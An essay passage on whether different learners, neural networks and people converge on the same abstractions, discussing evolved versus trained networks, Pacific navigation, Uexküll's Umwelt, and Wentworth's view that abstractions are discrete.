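Wolpert's inner-product formula implies that a successful learner must be aligned with the problems it faces, but the formula covers only the learner's predictions, not how it produces them. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. In one case, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two kinds of network that drew the same picture. One had evolved through many small changes, with people choosing which pictures to keep, and the other had learned the finished picture by ordinary training. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture.

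Each network had learned only one picture, and having to draw many might have made them more alike, as Huh and colleagues would predict. But people also solve complex practical problems with very different abstractions. Traditional navigators in the Pacific pictured a third island to one side of their route and tracked its position against the stars as they travelled. Some Western anthropologists, used to maps seen from above, mistook this island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. Navigating by the island and navigating by a map both get a boat to its destination, and both keep track of how much of the journey remains. They are therefore evidence against a single efficient summary, but not against all convergence.

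### Different bodies and goals

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in 1934 that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, which he called its *Umwelt*. A tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes. Koepke and colleagues apply the term to vision and language models, whose worlds overlap only partly. *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argues that useful abstractions depend on the observer. Quine's evolutionary account of our innate sense of similarity already implied this. An animal that hunts in the dark, for example, would gain little from human distinctions of colour.

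Wentworth accepts that goals influence which abstractions a mind uses. Aliens with no interest in the Earth's surface, for example, would probably have no concept of trees. But Wentworth expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that goals only select from a fixed set. A mind would either have the concept of a tree or lack it, with no continuum of slightly different concepts in between.

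This is plausible for trees, whose many properties occur together, and for the temperature of a gas. It is less plausible for colours, which languages divide at different points along a continuous range. Vision and language models seem to fit both cases, since they largely agree on categories such as cars but disagree about which cars are most alike.
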